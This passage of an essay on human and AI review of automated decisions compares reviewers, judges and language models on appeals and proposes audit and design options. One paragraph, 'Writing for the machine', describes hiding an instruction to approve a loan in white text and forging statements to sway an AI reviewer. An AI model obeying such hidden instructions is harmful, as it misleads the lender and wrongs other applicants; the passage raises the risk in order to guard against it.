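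Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and almost 70 per cent did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

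### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a loan or a job. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a program that either ignored gender and nationality or favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

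Participants followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, but those with the discriminatory program favoured men. They did not follow the software blindly, since even when the program clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. They overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences, and it did not reduce their nationality bias. Participants had only a few euros at stake, but the result shows that reviewers can let discrimination through even when they often disagree with the software.

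### Replies from the field

The best evidence against Green comes from a randomised trial in American child protection. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 families in the sample, the teams could consult a score that predicted a child's risk of removal from home. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent among the children in those cases, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

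The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest the score drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate the teams did better with the algorithm than it would have done alone. This is strong evidence that people and software can work well together. But the teams used the score as one source of information while making a decision, whereas Ana's reviewer would start from a finished refusal.

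Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two equally accurate models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission. The officers evidently did not just follow the scores, but the experiment could not measure whether they caught mistakes, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

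Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, likewise see little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. The first randomised trial in a court covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time and made about as many errors as they did without them. Grimon and Mills point out that this trial evaluated only one judge.

These studies weaken Green's first claim by showing that many professionals do not defer to software. They are weaker evidence against his second, because an agency can still use an independent-minded reviewer as an excuse for a bad system. The child protection trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce before they rely on human reviewers.

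### Checking an output and hearing an appeal

The people in these studies were using or checking a machine's output, not answering a complaint about it. Some had other information about the person they were assessing. The admissions officers could read applicants' essays, and judges may notice a defendant's remorse. But in an appeal, the reviewer also has an objection to the decision and perhaps new evidence. None of the experiments measures how well people decide in that situation, so their error rates can't be applied directly to appeals.

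Ana's appeal should be easier to review than most of the tasks in these studies, because she has identified the entry to check and documents can settle whether it is correct. But a reviewer may want to defend their own employer's first decision, or may suspect that the applicant's documents are forged. The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage and on online platforms do not show whether the decisions that reviewers reversed were wrong.

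An experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could take refusals known to be right or wrong and randomly give reviewers the file alone, the file with an objection, or the file with an objection and evidence. Some objections would have to be unfounded, because a reviewer who accepted every objection would otherwise appear to make no mistakes when given one.

### Conditions for effective review

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the case for any particular design rests on indirect evidence.

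*Authority.* The child protection teams had full discretion. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Maria De-Arteaga and others, in which hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the software had miscalculated it, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The bail judges had full authority too, but most of them used it badly. Employees who put their company first are also unlikely to use their formal authority. In interviews, the Joint Research Centre's participants said they would not challenge their employer's guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

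The evidence that more time helps reviewers catch errors is weaker than one might expect. Lane and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on AI when people had to screen proposals quickly, but they did not compare this with slow screening. The child protection teams had only minutes for each family and still did well. A reviewer needs enough time to read the evidence, but extra time may not improve her judgement.

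Access to data is the condition with the best support. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. The best bail judges also benefited from such information, while weaker ones misused it, for example by treating an out-of-state address as a sign of danger. Reviewers therefore need to know which facts matter.

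The Greek teachers stayed too close to a wrong mark even when they thought a colleague had given it, which is a reason to let reviewers judge a case before they see the first result. But reviewers who judge first may then dismiss a correct result. In the hotel review experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged first, and when the AI disagreed they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time, although the AI was usually right. In an appeal, the reviewer could decide what the evidence proves before looking at the score.

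Reviewers cannot improve if they never learn how their decisions turned out, and the Joint Research Centre's participants complained about this. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people adjusted how often they agreed with a model after learning how accurate it had been, but not by enough. They still agreed about 75 per cent of the time with a model that was right only 55 per cent of the time. Records of reversals are probably more useful to someone who supervises the reviewers than to the reviewers themselves.

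### How an auditor could detect rubber-stamping

An auditor might begin with the share of decisions that reviewers reverse. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to assess whether human oversight is nominal. This figure isn't enough on its own, because the bail judges would easily have passed such a test.

The auditor can learn more by slipping in test files whose correct outcome she knows, as the Dutch regulator's draft suggests. She can then calculate:

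reviewer's skill = share of mistaken refusals reversed − share of correct refusals reversed

Suppose she gives three reviewers 50 mistaken and 50 correct refusals each.

| Reviewer | Mistaken refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Overall reversal rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 2 | 2 | 4% | 0 points |
| Guesses | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 points |
| Reads the files | 40 | 5 | 45% | 70 points |

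The second and third reviewers have similar reversal rates, but only the third helps applicants. A few test files are enough to reveal a serious problem, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors has only about a 3 per cent chance of missing five in a row (0.5⁵). Comparing two fairly good reviewers takes many more test files.

Time per case can help explain a poor result. If Ana sends twelve pages of bank statements and the reviewer rejects her appeal after 30 seconds without opening them, the reviewer has not considered her evidence. The auditor should also check whether complicated files take longer than simple ones, because a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on every file is probably not reading them. Time alone proves little, since a careful reviewer can compare two names in a minute and a file can stay open without being read. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is stronger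 evidence.

If the lender assigns appeals at random, the auditor can also compare the reviewers' reversal rates. Over hundreds of cases, each reviewer should receive a similar share of mistaken refusals. If one reverses 5 per cent and another 40 per cent, the outcome depends heavily on which reviewer gets the case. Similar rates would not show that the reviewers catch errors, because they might all be confirming refusals without checking them. The auditor would still need test appeals, some with genuine evidence and some without.

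## Letting a machine hear the appeal

If human reviewers often miss errors, a second AI system might catch more of them. Ana's lender could buy one from a different developer, give it her objection and documents, and authorise it to reverse the refusal. The system would correct the false entry and run the scorecard again, and she could have her loan within minutes.

The system that hears the appeal takes in facts that the first system never had and can change the result, whereas an explanation only describes a decision that stays in place.

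Such a system could avoid several problems with human review. It would not tire or have a daily quota to meet. It would also spare people the long wait for a human decision, which matters most to someone like Daniel, who may have no carer while he waits.

Software could also handle far more appeals at little extra cost. In the earlier example, chatbots led half of the lender's 10,000 refused applicants to appeal, and the reviewers corrected 400 errors but introduced 450. Suppose an AI reviewer also reverses 80 per cent of the 500 mistaken refusals, but only 2 per cent of the 4,500 correct ones. It would correct 400 errors and introduce 90. The AI reviewer is more accurate only because it wrongly reverses fewer correct refusals, so a fast system that was easy to fool would be no improvement.

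### The AI arbitrator

The best-known service of this kind settles disputes between businesses. In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes in November 2025, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system works only from documents, without hearings or live witnesses. According to Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

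Both parties must choose the service. The software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and revises the result if necessary (Mayer Brown, 2025). Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls this a "supervised workflow" because the human arbitrator signs the award and remains responsible for it. The service is therefore less radical than it sounds. It also differs from an appeal because it makes the first decision in a dispute. The best evidence of whether the supervision works would be how often arbitrators change the drafts and whether they notice errors in them.

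Courts use AI less formally. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) cites a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen that found courts already used it for administrative and judicial tasks. In one American appeal, a judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though it did not decide the case. Other judges are wary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had described using AI in his work, and quoted a senator's view that it "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

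Online platforms have the strongest financial reason to automate appeals because they receive millions of complaints, but the Digital Services Act does not let them decide those complaints by software alone.

### Comparing language models with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A tribunal had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Some participants received a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same question) that supported the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. The materials also portrayed the defendant as either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference that should not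 have affected the answer to the legal question.

Law students had taken the same test. The table gives the approximate share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| | Precedent supports the conviction | Precedent points to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 runs) | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

GPT-4o and the students paid attention to precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The judges showed no sign of following precedent and were harder on the unsympathetic defendant. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it only 40 per cent of the time. With so few judges, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference in that version was too large to be explained by chance.

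Even when precedent favoured the defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about three quarters of its runs. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding decisions, although the difference between the model and the students was not statistically significant. They also asked the model how 25 judges would vote, and in every version of the case it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction. They suggest that it may have learned from its training data that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. An appeal system with that bias could reject valid objections because most objections fail.

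In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5, a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A passenger had injuries worth $750,000 from a car accident. Kansas law limited her compensation to $250,000, while Nebraska law set no limit. The task was to decide which state's law applied. In one version, the court was in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In another, it was in South Dakota, whose looser standard is to apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

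GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks. They also seem to have disliked Kansas law's limit on compensation, since they chose that law in 31 per cent of cases when the expected share was 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges may have wanted the injured woman to receive full compensation. They also doubt that every unexpected answer was a mistake, because South Dakota's standard lets a judge weigh other facts, such as where the accident happened.

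These results favour an AI reviewer for Ana, whose appeal depends on applying a clear rule to a corrected fact. They are less reassuring for Daniel, because if the legal test is whether he can manage alone, a system that followed the points table perfectly would confirm the decision he is complaining about. Chatbots' judgements of what a reasonable person would do are close to people's but don't match them perfectly, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

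Not all models are as consistent as GPT-5. Posner and Saran cite research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who gave older models the same legal disputes repeatedly and found that some changed their answers on up to half of them. But *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared three families of models with 123 retired judges on two invented criminal cases, and found that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. With a consistent model, Daniel and his neighbour wouldn't get different results by luck, but they could still both get the same wrong result.

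### Whether people find a machine judge fair

People might reject even an accurate AI reviewer if they felt that nobody had listened to them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that laypeople rated invented legal proceedings as fairer with a human judge than with an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that was easier to interpret. An AI judge that did both could seem about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The preference for human judges was related more to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than to distinctively human qualities such as empathy.

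That finding suggests the gap could shrink as people come to think of AI as accurate. But *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) found that the type of case matters. Participants recognised that algorithms were cheaper and faster, yet trusted human judges more, and their trust in algorithms was especially low in emotionally complex cases. Ana might accept a machine that compares two dates of birth, while Daniel might not want one to decide how much exhaustion he should bear.

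Familiarity with AI may also increase trust in it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. However, people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to start using it, and arbitrators are not in the position of someone who has just lost a benefit.

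Adding a person can make a system more popular without making it better. In a prediction task with 292 participants, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendations. They were least likely to adjust the worst recommendations, so their adjustments made the results less accurate. Fairness ratings therefore cannot settle who should hear appeals. A hearing before software could reassure people even if nothing they said affected the outcome, much as empty explanations did in the experiments on trust.

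### Errors that both systems share

A second system helps only to the extent that it gets different cases wrong. Suppose all 1,000 of the lender's wrongly refused applicants appeal to an AI reviewer that misses 10 per cent of errors at random. It would leave 100 of them wrongly refused. But if 400 of the errors came from a weakness that both systems share, the reviewer would repeat all 400 and miss 10 per cent of the other 600, leaving 460 people wrongly refused.

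GPT-4.1 showed an extreme form of such a weakness in Posner and Saran's tests. It always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. If a Wyoming court used this model for both the decision and the appeal, the appeal would confirm the mistake every time.

Buying the second system from a different company may not be enough. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave identical answers in every version of the accident case. Such agreement is good when the law is clear, but under a looser standard, two models that apply it equally rigidly would confirm each other's decisions. The systems may also share data. If the AI reviewer looks up Ana's payment history in the same database as the scorecard, it will find the same missed payment, which was a stranger's, so it must give weight to the evidence she sends.

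### Writing for the machine

Once people know that software reads their appeals, some will write to influence it. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to "wildly different conclusions" about what a legal text meant. An applicant with access to the same model could test fifty versions of her letter and send the one that got the best result. She could also hide an instruction to approve the loan in white type on a white page, or use AI to forge a bank statement. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that parties who understand AI could gain an unfair advantage, and treats an appeal to a human judge as a safeguard.

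Better models may be harder to manipulate. GPT-5's answers stayed the same when Posner and Saran reworded their instructions, though they weren't trying to trick it. A lender can also reduce the risk by relying less on what applicants write. In Ana's case, the lender could ask the credit bureau to confirm whose payment it was, so her wording would hardly matter.

### Who controls the second system

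The lender would choose the AI reviewer, write its instructions and decide which documents it received. Choosing a model can mean choosing a view of the law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five leading models on whether a business should break a contract for a better offer if it could fully compensate the other side, and concludes that "model choice is jurisprudential". A lender could test several models on old appeals and buy the one that reversed the fewest refusals, without telling it to be strict.

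Instructions can also have unintended effects. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it still treated the defendant's remorse as irrelevant, but precedent no longer clearly affected its decisions. A lender that added a harmless-looking sentence about "protecting responsible customers" would have to retest the system to find out what else had changed.

Both construction companies in an AAA case agree to the AI arbitrator, but Ana might find that she had agreed to her lender's in the small print. An outside body, such as a regulator or an ombudsman, could choose and test the system rather than the lender. It could also send in test appeals that the lender would not recognise. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) similarly proposes that judges try out leading models in a secure environment that the judiciary controls.

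Outside control would not settle who is accountable for a particular result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises a lecture in which Posner said that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. When the arguments are evenly balanced, he would rather have a person "flip the coin", because people can then argue about the choice.

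A signature on a decision does not guarantee that a person made it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian ruling that set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. It asks how anyone could detect such overreliance without an obvious sign such as an invented citation. One way would be to keep a record of what the arbitrator read and changed.

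### Three ways to divide the work

A lender doesn't have to choose between software and people. In an abstract that Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) reproduces, the three authors propose a way to identify where in the process high-performing models can work without violating due process. For appeals, there are three obvious candidates:

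- **AI first, human last.** The AI system decides every appeal, and anyone who loses can ask for a person.
- **AI may only grant.** The AI system can reverse a refusal but not confirm one, so every appeal that it does not grant goes to a person.
- **AI prepares the file.** The AI system collects the evidence and lists the points in dispute, and a person decides every appeal.

The table applies them to the lender's original 280 appeals, of which 100 are against mistaken refusals. It assumes that both the AI system and the employees reverse 80 per cent of mistaken refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones. Half of the people whose appeals the AI system rejects ask for a person. Employees need 20 minutes for an ordinary file and 10 for a prepared one.

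| Design | Files that staff read | Staff hours | Mistaken refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, human last | 91 | 30 | 88 | 26 |
| AI may only grant | 182 | 61 | 96 | 34 |
| AI prepares the file | 280 | 47 | 80 | 18 |

Having the AI system hear appeals first is the cheapest design, but it mainly protects applicants who persist. Of the 20 people the system wrongly turns down, ten never reach an employee, perhaps because they are ill or believe that two refusals must be right. The lender could reduce that number by letting applicants send their file to an employee with a single click. Where the law entitles applicants to human review, the lender would also have to make sure that the AI stage did not become an obstacle.

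If the AI can grant appeals but not reject them, nobody loses an appeal without a person having considered the case. In the example, this design corrects the most wrongful refusals but also reverses the most correct ones, because everyone who appeals gets two chances. Reversing correct refusals may be acceptable for small loans, but it is more serious when a mistaken approval takes a flat from a family that needs it more. The design also gives people the greatest incentive to fool the software, since no employee checks the appeals it grants. The lender should therefore have someone re-examine a random sample of those appeals.

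The figures for both designs are probably optimistic. The appeals left after the AI stage will tend to be the difficult ones, and employees will know that the AI system did not grant them. Mixing in some appeals that skipped the AI stage would make it harder for employees to assume that every appeal they review is weak.

Having the AI prepare the file gives everyone a human decision, but it saves time only if employees can rely on the preparation. Unlike the AAA's service, it gives the employee no draft decision to approve, but she still depends on what the software selects. In the war crimes experiment, the trial judgment averaged about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o to read along with everything else, so Posner and Saran had the model summarise it first. They acknowledge that a summary can lose details that matter. Newer models can read much more at once, but an employee with ten minutes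 will still rely on the summary, and she should be able to open the original wherever the summary seems to lack detail.

Ana would do best if the AI could grant her appeal, because it could correct her file the same day. If the software did not recognise her documents, an employee would look at them. For Daniel, the agency could let software renew his support when the case is clear. Otherwise, the software could prepare his file for an official, who would talk to him before his carer stops coming. The official should read his doctor's letter herself, in case the summary includes that he can wash, dress and cook but omits that he has to lie down after each one.
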